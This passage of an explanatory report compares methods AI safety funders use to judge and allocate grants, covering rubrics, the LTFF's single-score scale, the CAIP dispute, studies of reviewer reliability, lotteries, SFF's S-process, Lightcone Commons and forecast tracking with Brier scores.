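| Strategic judgment | The plan sets out what would make the team change course | 15 | 12 |
| Awareness of risks | A ranked list of likely failures and harms, with responses | 15 | 12 |
| Cost-effectiveness | Costs in line with those of similar groups | 15 | 12 |
| Scale | A request within the fund's usual range | 10 | 10 |
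| Total | | 100 | 71 |

The proposal fails by four points, and anyone who reads the table can see that it lost most of them on track record. They can also see how much the result depends on the weights. With 35 points for theory of change and 10 for track record, the same evidence would have scored 76.5 and the team would have received the grant.

A grantmaker using overall judgment reads the same file and phones two people who have worked with the aides. Both say that one of the aides wrote most of a reporting law that another state passed, though a senior colleague took the credit. Her work earned no points under the rubric because she hadn't led the project. The grantmaker thinks it matters more than anything else in the file and approves the grant. A second grantmaker might hear the same story, worry that nobody on the team has managed a budget, and say no. Neither has to state how much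 weight they gave the phone calls, so an outsider can't tell whether the decision was based on a good inference or was a favour to a friend.

Rubrics also add points together, even though the steps of a theory of change multiply. A well-run project that can't affect the risk of a catastrophe has no value to this fund, but it would still pass with 75 points if it scored zero for theory of change and full marks for everything else. The fund could prevent this by setting a minimum score for each criterion.

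#### A single score from −5 to +5

Before it closed, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) used a method between written scoring and overall judgment. One fund manager assessed each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. That threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023, when the fund had unusually many good applications and unusually few donations. An application with scores of 4, 3 and 1 averages 2.67, so it would have passed in the spring of 2023 and failed in August.

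The fund used invented examples to show donors what each level meant. With about $5 million for six months, it could fund everything scoring at least 2.5, including nine months of support for a gifted graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations. With $7.5 million, it could also fund grants scoring as low as 2.0, such as $85,000 for a computer science graduate who had already received a training grant without producing substantial results.

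These scores have limited use as measurements. Managers mainly tried to judge whether a grant would pass the threshold, and they scored obvious cases less carefully, so a 4 did not mean twice the value of a 2. The fund also had no list of criteria for awarding points. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund describes the same scale in *Our grantmaking process*, with a likely threshold between 2.5 and 3. In the S-process, which a later section explains, evaluators give more than one number per project.

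### The dispute over CAIP

In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, published a long argument for rubrics. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), Longview, the LTFF, Macroscopic and evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund had all declined to support CAIP, and it could no longer pay its staff. He sent his draft to all five funders before publishing it, and several corrected factual errors.

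He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. A housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever the organisers couldn't count, and everyone could see the final scores. He wanted AI safety funders to do something similar. Grantmakers could still overrule the total if they wrote down why.

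He published two of the rejection letters. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skills. It found the lobbying record better than it had first thought, but still not strong enough. It concluded that CAIP's counterfactual impact fell short of the especially high bar it set for lobbying groups, which get less favourable tax treatment. Longview wrote that it had more promising policy projects than its donors could fund. Neither letter contained a score. The LTFF sent a form rejection, and Macroscopic gave no reasons.

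The Open Philanthropy letter gives substantive reasons, but an applicant could not have used them to work out what standard to meet. CAIP's director still didn't know how many meetings with officials or edits to bills the organization should have achieved with $2 million. He wrote that if he had known in 2023, he might have turned the work down or directed it elsewhere. The main reason for the rejection, counterfactual impact, was also not among the six published criteria, although Coefficient calls that list incomplete.

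Similarly, a prospective donor wrote in *GiveWell for AI safety* that they wanted to know why Open Philanthropy had funded the research group Timaeus but not other groups on a list. Kim talked to grantmakers at large funders and reports that they don't seem to have a written strategy to judge proposals against.

#### The count of grantmakers' backgrounds

The director also argued that funders' staff favour research because they used to be researchers. He used LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies to classify the people who appeared to work on AI safety grants at the five funders. He found one clear expert in political advocacy, five close calls and ten people with a little political experience. He counted each close call as half an expert and each of the ten as 15% of one, for a total of 5. He also counted 15 people whose background was mainly in research, and added part-credit for some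 of the others to reach 19. By this count, the funders had almost four researchers for every advocate, while he estimated that the field of US AI governance had about three.

The ratio depends on how he classified the close calls. If all five count only as advocates, it falls to 16.5 researchers to 7.5 advocates, or about two to one. The basic finding that researchers outnumber advocates still holds.

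The explanation is harder to support. Funders hire from the field they fund, so a field with three researchers per advocate would tend to produce grantmaking teams full of researchers even without bias. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to show similar research and advocacy proposals to grantmakers with different backgrounds and compare their scores. Some funders had begun to respond to the shortage of political experience anyway. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, and Longview advertised for an AI policy specialist that June.

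#### What the funders' side can answer

One grantmaker told the director that applicants would game any published targets, an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. If a funder paid for meetings with Congress, advocates could book many meetings with junior aides who have no say over AI bills. The director replied that the funder could also score the quality of meetings. He pointed out that restaurants know what is on a food inspector's checklist, and the easiest way to pass is to clean the kitchen.

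The restaurant comparison is weak because inspectors know that dirty kitchens make people ill, but nobody knows how much, if at all, a meeting with a congressional aide reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. An honest group could meet every target and still achieve nothing, and a group that dropped its meetings to pursue a better idea would lose points.

Unusual projects are also hard to score with a rubric. The Long-Term Future Fund wanted to be "very willing to fund weird things" when its managers personally believed in them. A rubric can list only the kinds of evidence its writers expect, so the first project of its type will probably score badly on track record and on comparisons with similar work. The director's rule allows exceptions, but a busy grantmaker who has to defend each one in writing will probably make fewer.

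A funder may also want its staff to disagree. An LTFF manager told the director that the fund deliberately chose people with different principles and so had no common criteria. A single rubric would settle their disagreements in favour of whoever wrote it. This is a problem for the director's own argument, because research-minded staff would probably write a research-minded rubric, and their bias would then look like policy. He replied that each grantmaker could publish their own criteria. That would keep the variety and let applicants know what to expect, though it would not remove the bias.

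Some evidence can't go into a public score. The LTFF lowered its opinion of applicants when it learned of signs of deceit, or of rumours of bad conduct that weren't serious enough for a formal inquiry. A fund that published its scores would have to leave such information out or risk spreading false rumours.

Evaluators also have little time. The LTFF, whose managers mostly had other jobs, received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023 and funded 263. Zvi writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post* that he spent well over the required hours evaluating applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and still had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. Several funders limit feedback for the same reason. Coefficient did not plan to comment on most of the short forms in its governance call, and Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025) warned that most applicants would get no personal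 feedback. The director calculated that Open Philanthropy could afford about $600,000 a year to design and explain rubrics, roughly half a percent of its spending on AI governance, but the funders were short of staff time rather than money. Clear criteria might save some of that time by discouraging hopeless applications, although nobody has measured this for AI safety.

The director makes a good case for openness. A funder could publish rough weights and record a score for each criterion without having to follow the total. He offers less evidence that rubrics would lead to better choices, and studies of scientific grant review suggest the improvement would be modest.

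### How often reviewers agree

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks small panels of scientists to score proposals on set criteria. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied this process with 43 reviewers and 25 real proposals. They found no agreement among reviewers about the quality of the same proposal, in either the scores or the written comments. The result depended more on who reviewed a proposal than on what was in it. One of the researchers, quoted in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), explained that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers turned the same number of weaknesses into different scores.

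The test was hard because all 25 proposals had won funding, some at once and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Reviewers might find it easier to tell a good proposal from a bad one than to rank good ones. A larger experiment with 412 scientists addressed this by using 48 proposals, half of which the NIH had turned down. Agreement was still low on every part of the official rubric.

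Discussion makes reviewers look more reliable than they are. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before the panels met, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so one panel's consensus did not predict another's. AI safety grantmakers talk to each other a great deal, so when several of them like a project, they may not have reached that view independently.

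The largest recent study covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, estimated the reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging several reviews helps, according to a standard formula:

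> reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one review and k is the number of independent reviewers. If r is 0.18, three reviewers have a combined reliability of 0.40, and it takes 14 to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. If r is 0.29, it takes eight to reach 0.75. If the two people who approve a typical Coefficient grant were independent and only as reliable as the Norwegian reviewers, their combined reliability would be between 0.31 and 0.45.

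That comparison is unfair to Coefficient in one respect, because its investigators spend weeks on a grant and talk to the applicants, while most scientific reviewers only read a proposal. More effort helped a little in Norway, where reviewers with greater responsibility for assessing an application disagreed about 6% less than other panel members. Reviewers chosen for their expertise disagreed about 15% more, the opposite of what Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted. The comparison favors Coefficient in another respect, because the second person reads the investigator's case before deciding and so is not independent.

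Removing harsh or lenient reviewers would hardly reduce disagreement, because stable differences between reviewers explained only 3% of the variation in it. Hesselberg and colleagues think clearer criteria and more structured reviews would work better, but expect only small gains. Three of the four funders already shared a set of criteria from 2019. Some disagreement is useful, since reviewers with different knowledge notice different faults.

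Reviewers agree more often about which applications to reject than about which to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application deserved money for 81 to 82% of the weaker applications, but for only 33 to 35% of the top ones. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because when few applications clear a line, even two unreliable reviewers will agree more often about the many below it. Even so, a rubric looks more useful for screening out weak proposals than for ranking good ones.

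### Whether high scores predict good results

Reviewers could disagree a lot and still pick the better projects on average. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) tested this with more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse tended to lead to 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer high-impact papers, and their research drew 15% fewer citations. The relationship held after controlling for the researchers' past publications, past grants, institutions and career stage, so the scores carried some information that a CV did not.

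*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that a later reanalysis of the data was less encouraging. The scores identified the top 2% of proposals but had almost no predictive power for the rest of the top 20%. In that group, a score could pick the more productive of two grants about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. Both results can be right, because a very weak relationship can be clear across 130,000 grants and still be of little help in choosing between two of them. Most NIH funding decisions fall in the range where the scores predicted least.

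Neither analysis could show what the rejected projects would have achieved. Citations also partly measure fame, so a well-known scientist may attract both a high score and more citations. In its slides on the study, COSSA (2015), a group of US social science associations, raises a stricter standard that fits AI safety better. Reviewers should give their best scores to the best projects that nobody else would fund. An NIH reviewer who always picked famous laboratories might predict citations well and still not meet this standard.

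AI safety funders can use the method more easily than the results. They rarely have an outcome as easy to count as citations, and few have made enough grants to detect a weak relationship. The LTFF's 820 grants would be too few to reliably detect one as weak as that in the NIH reanalysis.

### Lotteries among the plausible

If reviewers can reject weak proposals but can't rank good ones, a funder could stop ranking the good ones. Pier's group proposed a modified lottery, described in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. Reviewers would remove the weaker proposals, and a random draw would decide which of the rest got money. Their experiment gave a reason to try this but did not test it. A trial would assign some money by lottery and some by panel, then follow the results of both.

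How much value a lottery would lose depends on how much the surviving proposals differ in value. Suppose 40 proposals survive the first screening and the fund can pay for 10. Of the 40, 39 are worth 1 unit each and one is worth 10. A lottery has a 25% chance of including the best project and yields 12.25 units on average. Grantmakers who have a 50% chance of spotting that project, but otherwise choose at random, would get 14.5 units on average. If the best project is worth 100 units, the averages become 34.75 and 59.5. A lottery therefore suits a fund whose good projects are similar in value, but a fund that relies on rare large successes could lose a lot of value by using one.

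CAIP's director proposed something similar for a different reason. He argued that if grantmakers can't estimate a project's effect even to the nearest factor of ten, they may as well give high priority to every plausible project in the most effective category, which he thought was advocacy. Grantmakers would then face the difficult judgment when choosing the category instead of the projects. A lottery has the same limitation, because somebody still has to decide which proposals enter the draw. In AI safety, that person would also have to exclude projects that could do serious harm.

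### Help from AI

AI tools could make scoring cheaper, and they would apply the same criteria to the five-hundredth proposal as to the first. There is little evidence on how well they judge grants. NationSwell, a network for leaders in philanthropy and business, advises grantmakers to keep people responsible for decisions, have them verify the output, and adapt the tools to each kind of evaluation. This advice is sensible, but NationSwell doesn't support it with a trial that compares AI scores with human scores or with later results.

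For now, the safest uses of AI models are probably checks that a person can confirm quickly, such as whether a budget adds up or whether a proposal overlooks a similar project. Scoring is riskier. Applicants can quickly and easily game a rubric by running their drafts through the same model and revising until the score improves. A fund that used an AI company's model to score a proposal for auditing that company would also be relying on a dominant actor's product to make its decision.

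Running the same model more times would not solve the reliability problem either. The formula for averaging reviews assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes, but ten runs of one model will tend to make the same ones.

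## Combining the judgments of several evaluators

Averaging several evaluators' scores gives a more reliable number but favours projects that nobody dislikes. A fund can instead give each evaluator a share of the budget to spend. The S-process (short for "simulation process") uses software to do this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has used it since 2019 to advise Jaan Tallinn and other donors.

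### How the S-process works

Each evaluator draws a marginal value curve for every applicant they assess, showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The curve usually starts high and slopes down, and it reaches zero where the applicant could not use more money well. The evaluators then discuss the applicants and revise their curves.

The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators to show how much it values letting each one direct the next dollar. If it trusts one evaluator most, it might let her allocate the first few million and turn to the others as her best ideas run out. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the software uses both sets of curves to simulate many ways of delegating the budget. In each simulation, the evaluators take turns giving the next small sum to their best remaining option. The funder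 can adjust its trust in each evaluator during the round, and it makes the final changes to the grants.

Because the curves cover every grant size, the funder can see what more money would buy before setting the budget. This may be why the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) often gives more than it planned. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists no round from 2019 to 2024 that distributed less than estimated. The round in the first half of 2023 distributed $21 million, compared with an estimate of $10 million.

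### Enthusiasm or consensus

Suppose a funder has $300,000 and two evaluators, A and B, who hand it out in steps of $50,000. Each of three projects can use up to $150,000. The scores below give the value of each successive $50,000.

| Project | A's scores | B's scores | Average | Grant from separate budgets | Grant from averaged curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9, 8, 7 | 0, 0, 0 | 4.5, 4, 3.5 | $150,000 | $75,000 |
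| Y | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6 | $0 | $150,000 |
| Z | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 7 | 4.5, 4, 3.5 | $150,000 | $75,000 |

If each evaluator has a budget of $150,000, A spends it all on X, because even the third step there is worth 7, while Y is worth only 6. B does the same with Z. Y gets nothing, although it is the only project they both like. If the funder averages the curves and allocates the whole $300,000 by the average, Y gets its full $150,000 first. X and Z then get $50,000 each, tie for the last $50,000 and split it. Projects that all the evaluators like therefore do better under averaging than under separate budgets, which favor projects that one evaluator loves.

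By their own scores, both evaluators do better under averaging. With separate budgets, A gets 24 units of value, all from X. With averaged curves, A gets 31, with 18 from Y and 13 from X. B's totals are the same. With separate budgets, neither evaluator has a reason to move money alone, since A would lose 7 units and gain 6 by moving the last $50,000 from X to Y. If they talked first and each agreed to move $50,000, both totals would rise to 29, so the discussions can improve the result even if nobody changes their mind about a project.

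If the funder trusted A more than B and gave them $200,000 and $100,000, A would finish funding X and put the last $50,000 into Y, while Z would lose $50,000. With $450,000 in total, all three projects could be fully funded under either method, so the choice of method matters only when money is short. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has evaluated grants for SFF four times, struggled to find worthy applications in 2021. Mowshowitz (2025) writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that there were more high-quality applications in 2025 than in 2024, and that many of them were outgrowing what the evaluators could support.

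Which method is better depends on why the evaluators disagree. If they are all making noisy guesses about the same thing, the optimizer's curse applies to them too, because the most enthusiastic evaluator has probably overrated the project. Averaging twelve independent estimates would cancel out most of the error. But if A knows X's field well and B gave X a zero out of ignorance, averaging their scores halves A's better-informed estimate.

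Scientific reviewers agree little with one another, which suggests that their judgments are very noisy and favours averaging them. But a fund looking for rare large successes has a reason to tolerate some noise, because a project with that potential may at first have only one supporter who understands it.

### SFF's 2025 round

In 2025, SFF's twelve evaluators recommended $34.33 million in grants. Six worked on a general Main Track. Three worked on a Freedom Track, for projects that protect liberty and prevent concentrations of authority, and three on a Fairness Track, for projects that use AI to empower people who have little power. Evaluators could also recommend money for applicants from other tracks, and often did.

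SFF also created a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator that uses the average of all twelve people's curves. Each person has equal influence on it. The table shows who recommended what for six of the applicants, in thousands of dollars.

| Applicant | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Averaged evaluator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
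| PIBBSS, a research organisation | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 | 1,014 |
| SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA | 1,423 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Palisade Research | 477 | 441 | 0 | 216 | 1,133 |
| FAR.AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |

The averaged evaluator directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total, so the round mostly rewarded enthusiasm. About a third of the 88 listed projects got all their money from a single track. FAR.AI and GovAI did well in the same way as Y in the example. FAR.AI received almost three times as much from the averaged evaluator as from the three tracks combined. FAR.AI, GovAI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism together received 42% of the averaged evaluator's money.

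The tracks seem to have disagreed sharply about MIRI, which has warned about the risks of advanced AI for many years, but the figures show who would fund it, which isn't quite the same as who approved of it. Once the Freedom evaluators had covered most of what MIRI could use, another dollar was worth less to everyone else. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was also one of the six Main Track evaluators and presumably had to stay out of the decision. SecureDNA is a clearer example of the opposite pattern, although the Main Track's $1.4 million would also have given the Freedom evaluators less reason to fund it.

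The division of money between the tracks also departed from SFF's plans. SFF had expected the Freedom and Fairness evaluators to direct $2 million to $4 million per group. The Freedom evaluators directed $13.99 million, or about $4.7 million per person, and the Fairness evaluators $1.8 million, or $600,000 per person. The twelve evaluators on the panel therefore did not have equal influence. Either Tallinn trusted the Freedom evaluators more, or the Freedom evaluators wanted to fund more projects; the totals fit both explanations.

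### Nine minutes per application

The 2026 round was larger. According to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds and tracks that year, including $10 million to $20 million from the Main Track. Recommendations for the main round alone totaled $64 million, according to Manifund's bulletin.

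Applications also rose, from about 120 in 2025 to about 200, but SFF still told evaluators to expect about 30 hours of work. That allows an average of nine minutes per application, or 36 minutes if an evaluator assessed only the required 50. One of the six Main Track evaluators published a critique, *SFF is very suboptimal*, during the round. SFF had asked for a first pass through 150 to 200 applications in one hour, or about 20 seconds each. The evaluator thinks they read no application in full, and says that colleagues often worked from AI summaries. The head of the company that runs SFF replied that evaluators divided the deeper reviews between them, and that the required work had otherwise not changed since 2025.

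Mowshowitz considers the specific criticisms valid. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he writes that the process was "clearly breaking down" in 2026 under the number of applications. He still views SFF positively overall. Even the critic guesses that the grants produce over half the value that a better system could get from the same budget.

Curves are also easier to get wrong than a single score. One experienced evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could do any good with money beyond $1.7 million. The critic objected, and the evaluator raised the limit for some applicants. An evaluator, possibly the same one, replied that the figure had made more sense in context. If nobody had objected, the software would have applied the limit to every applicant in the round as if the evaluator had carefully considered it for each one.

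*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* describes the main alternative as a foundation that takes a donor's money and general directions and decides the details itself. A foundation's staff can follow a grantee for years, whereas nobody at SFF is responsible for following an applicant from one round to the next. SFF's evaluators also often don't know what other funders are planning, so they may fund work that Good Ventures would have covered, which reduces the grant's counterfactual impact. In return, the donor hands over much less power to SFF's evaluators, who have to win the donor's trust again in each round, than to a foundation's permanent staff, who can drift away from the donor's aims over the years.

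### Many funders on one platform

Lightcone Commons, which launched in 2026, opens the method to many funders at once. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, and his team helped build the software behind SFF. Anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year can join as a funder and leave without committing any money. Each funder writes a funding order, which ranks projects, evaluators or both by where the next dollar should go (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*).

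Funders who agree on a grant split its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a funder with $10 million and another with $2 million both want a project to have $120,000. The larger funder pays $100,000 and the smaller one $20,000. If the smaller funder thinks the project should have $150,000, it pays the last $30,000 alone. This removes much of the reason to wait for somebody else to pay first, the standoff Stein-Perlman warned about. It doesn't help a project like Y, though, because A and B would still run out of money before reaching Y on either list.

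Funders pay an extra 5% on each grant, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they followed. A $20 million round would bring the platform $600,000 and the evaluators $400,000, before discounts for large funders. An evaluator therefore earns more when funders grant more on its advice, and earns nothing by advising a funder to wait. Funders can stop following an evaluator whose advice turns out badly, but in AI safety they may not find out for years.

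Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others gave as much, and Dustin Moskovitz planned about $5 million. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund planned about $2 million each, and the rest was to come from smaller and anonymous donors. Lightcone Commons has since decided the first round's grants, as it announces in *The commons without the tragedy*.

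No method of combining evaluators changes where the money comes from. Tallinn and Moskovitz account for roughly 60% of the money on that list. Tallinn also funds SFF, and Moskovitz is one of the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, so most of the platform's first-round money was to come from people already among the field's largest donors. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, adds that Tallinn is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders.

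Lightcone Commons saves evaluators time by dropping the requirement that they look at every application. Evaluators can keep to subjects they know, as Mowshowitz plans to do. Staff also tag each application and rate it from one to five stars before the evaluators read it. The ratings save time, but they could sway every evaluator in the same direction. One reader asked Habryka whether staff would end up steering the money through their own criteria.

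The funders mostly judge the evaluators. Habryka suggests two to three hours for a funder who brings a trusted evaluator, about ten hours for one who has to choose among evaluators they don't know, and about 50 hours for one who wants to pick projects themselves. A funder who spends ten hours reading evaluators' arguments may learn who reasons well, but will not learn much about the projects.

### Committees and regranting

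A committee that averages evaluators' overall scores for each applicant, as the Long-Term Future Fund did, is even harder on projects that only one evaluator favors. Suppose A and B each give every project in the example one overall score, and the committee funds those that average at least 5. Y averages 6 and is funded. X and Z each get an 8 from one evaluator and a 0 from the other, so they average 4. The committee rejects them even if it has money left, whereas the averaged curves gave them $75,000 each. The advantage is that no evaluator can push a grant through alone.

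Regranting avoids combining judgments by letting each regrantor decide alone. The funder spreads its risk by choosing several regrantors. This is quick and suits grants too small to justify a panel's time. *Regranting in 2026* reports that a $7,200 Manifund grant paid for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness, a year before he founded Eleos AI. The weakness is that a regrantor's blind spots and friendships directly affect which grants are made.

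SFF combines regranting with the S-process by letting individuals make Speculation Grants while the evaluators are still working. Without these grants, applicants would wait about five months after the deadline for a decision. In April and May 2026, individuals approved more than $8 million in Speculation Grants. SFF counts each Speculation Grant towards the final recommendation, so the two judgments can be compared. In 2025, seven applicants received more from individuals than the evaluators later recommended. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, received $235,000, but the evaluators recommended $85,000. The excess for all seven was only $0.59 million, while $6.15 million of the final recommendations had already been paid out as Speculation Grants. This is mildly reassuring about individual judgment, but the comparison leaves out applicants who received a Speculation Grant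 and then no recommendation.

Lightcone Commons refunds individuals when the group later funds the same projects they did. If someone gives a project $10,000 from a direct-grant budget, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into that budget. A person who predicts the evaluators' choices well can keep spending the same money. This rewards good judgment, but it also rewards guessing what the evaluators like. Someone who backs projects that only they understand will run out of money, unless a funder notices and tops up the budget.

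### Gaming, shared opinions and personal ties

Splitting the cost of a grant gives participants a reason to hide that they want to fund it. Suppose A and B have $150,000 each, and both want Y to receive $100,000 before they fund anything else. If both are honest, each pays $50,000 to Y and has $100,000 left for their favourite project, which is X for A and Z for B. If A hides its interest in Y, B pays the whole $100,000. A then has $150,000 to spend on X, and B has only $50,000 for Z.

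With averaging, evaluators can instead benefit from exaggerating their scores. If A doubled X's scores in the original example to 18, 16 and 14, the averages would be 9, 8 and 7, so X and Y would get $150,000 each and Z would get nothing. SFF gives every evaluator equal influence on the averaged curves, which should limit the benefit of exaggerating.

Mowshowitz thinks that evaluators can game the S-process somewhat, but only in ways that others would notice, and says that SFF excludes people who try. Lightcone Commons shows each evaluator's funding order to all the others by default. Sharing these orders deters crude cheating, but it works less well against an evaluator who deliberately scores an applicant too low, because an honest low score looks the same.

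With separate budgets, evaluators also can't stop a harmful grant except by persuasion. B might give X a zero because B thinks it is useless or because B thinks it is dangerous, and A can fund it in either case. Lightcone Commons deliberately does not let funders block each other's grants. Habryka wants people with very different worldviews to be able to use it together, and a veto would let each camp stop the other's projects. However, the lack of a veto exposes the platform to the unilateralist's curse, since the most optimistic person on it can fund a harmful project alone.

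Adding evaluators improves a decision only if they make different mistakes. When every pair of evaluators has errors with the same correlation, a panel is worth this many independent people:

> equivalent independent evaluators = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With n = 12 and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the panel is equivalent to about 1.8 independent evaluators. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI safety evaluators, but there are reasons to expect it to be high, since they read each other's notes and many of them serve repeatedly. Of the six evaluators named in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), three served again on the same tracks in 2025. A fourth, Scott Alexander, announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* that he would help again in 2026. Mowshowitz and Soares, who both worked on SFF's 2025 round,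 were also among the first seven confirmed evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Returning evaluators know the applicants better, which is valuable when each application gets nine minutes, but they also bring their opinions from the previous year.

Some of these evaluators have close ties to likely applicants. Two of the seven, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, come from MIRI. Habryka selects evaluators for Lightcone Commons and evaluates applications himself. He also heads Lightcone Infrastructure, for which SFF recommended $1,311,000 in 2025. None of this shows that anyone has acted unfairly, and in a small field the people who know the projects best often work on them.

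Under the S-process, evaluators who have a conflict of interest can answer questions about an applicant but can't give it money. When evaluators have separate budgets, this rule can leave a good project unfunded. If A worked for X and so couldn't fund it, A's $150,000 would go to Y, and X would get nothing because B sees no value in it. Recusal also doesn't prevent all favours. If A works for Z and B works for X, each can fund the other's employer without voting on their own.

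## Checking whether past grants worked

AI safety funders seldom learn whether a grant worked. They are trying to prevent a catastrophe that may be years away or may never come, so a year without one doesn't show that last year's grants helped. When something good happens, such as a new law on AI testing, dozens of groups may have contributed to it. Funders also rarely follow the applicants they rejected, so they don't see what happens without their money.

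A grant's results fall on three levels, and funders can check the first two, which arrive sooner. Outputs are what a grantee produces, such as papers, datasets or trained staff. Intermediate outcomes are changes in what other people do, such as an AI company adopting a test or a legislature changing a law. The third level is a lower risk of catastrophe, which funders want but nobody can observe directly.

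In January 2024 one of Manifund's regrantors gave $190,000 to a project by a PhD student and an undergraduate, who used it to pay consultants for questions about hazardous knowledge. The project produced 3,600 questions on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Manifund reports that the set became the standard benchmark for research on making AI models forget such knowledge. This is an intermediate outcome, and it is still unknown whether the benchmark has made any attack less likely.

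### Forecasts written before the grant

A funder can write down what it expects from a grant and check later. At Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, write-ups recommending grants had an optional section for predictions. One investigator gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Prieto (2022) analysed the results in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions across all of Open Philanthropy's causes, not only AI safety. Of the 1,345 ready to score, staff had marked 382 true and 361 false.

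Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each forecast and the result:

> Brier score = sum of (probability − result)² ÷ number of forecasts

The result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Here are three invented forecasts about a grant for a new AI test:

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team finishes the test within a year | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
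| An AI company adopts it within two years | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| The team finds a second funder | 70% | No | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.54, so the Brier score is 0.54 ÷ 3 = 0.18. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Confident mistakes raise the score the most, and the third forecast accounts for nine tenths of the total.

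Open Philanthropy's score was 0.217, only a little better than always saying 50%. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, scored 0.21, though on very different questions.

The score combines two skills. One is calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Open Philanthropy was fairly well calibrated, except that its forecasts above 90% came true only slightly more than half the time. There were only eight of those, but a reader commenting on Prieto's post noticed signs of overconfidence at both ends of the scale. A line fitted to the results had a slope between 0.77 and 0.996 (a 95% interval), where 1 would mean no overconfidence.

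Resolution is the ability to give high probabilities to what will happen and low ones to what won't. Open Philanthropy scored 0.037 on this, out of a possible 0.25. This may be because investigators produced most forecasts in seconds or minutes. Resolution matters more than calibration for choosing grants, because a funder that gives every project a 50% chance may be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell which to fund. But these forecasts covered only grants that Open Philanthropy had approved, so we can't use them to judge how well it distinguished good proposals from bad ones.

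The scoring also had weaknesses. The investigator who made a prediction usually scored it too, often relying on what the grantee said. Staff had not scored 602 of the predictions that were ready as true or false, in many cases because they were waiting for the grant to come up for renewal, and these unscored predictions may differ from the scored ones. Some predictions were about the funder's own opinion, such as an 80% chance that it would want to renew the grant. GiveWell also has incomplete data, with results for only 198 of the 660 grant forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023.

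Even a perfect forecasting score would not measure counterfactual impact. An investigator could correctly predict that a team will publish a paper that it would have published without the grant. FutureSearch tries to fix this by forecasting outcomes with and without a donation, but only one of the two forecasts can be checked. The main benefit of writing forecasts down is that a funder can't later adjust its expectations to fit the results.

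### Outside reviews of grantees

An outsider can also look up what grantees did. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed 23 grants that the fund had made at least two years earlier, mostly by searching Google and two online forums. Sempere left out five other grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
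| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
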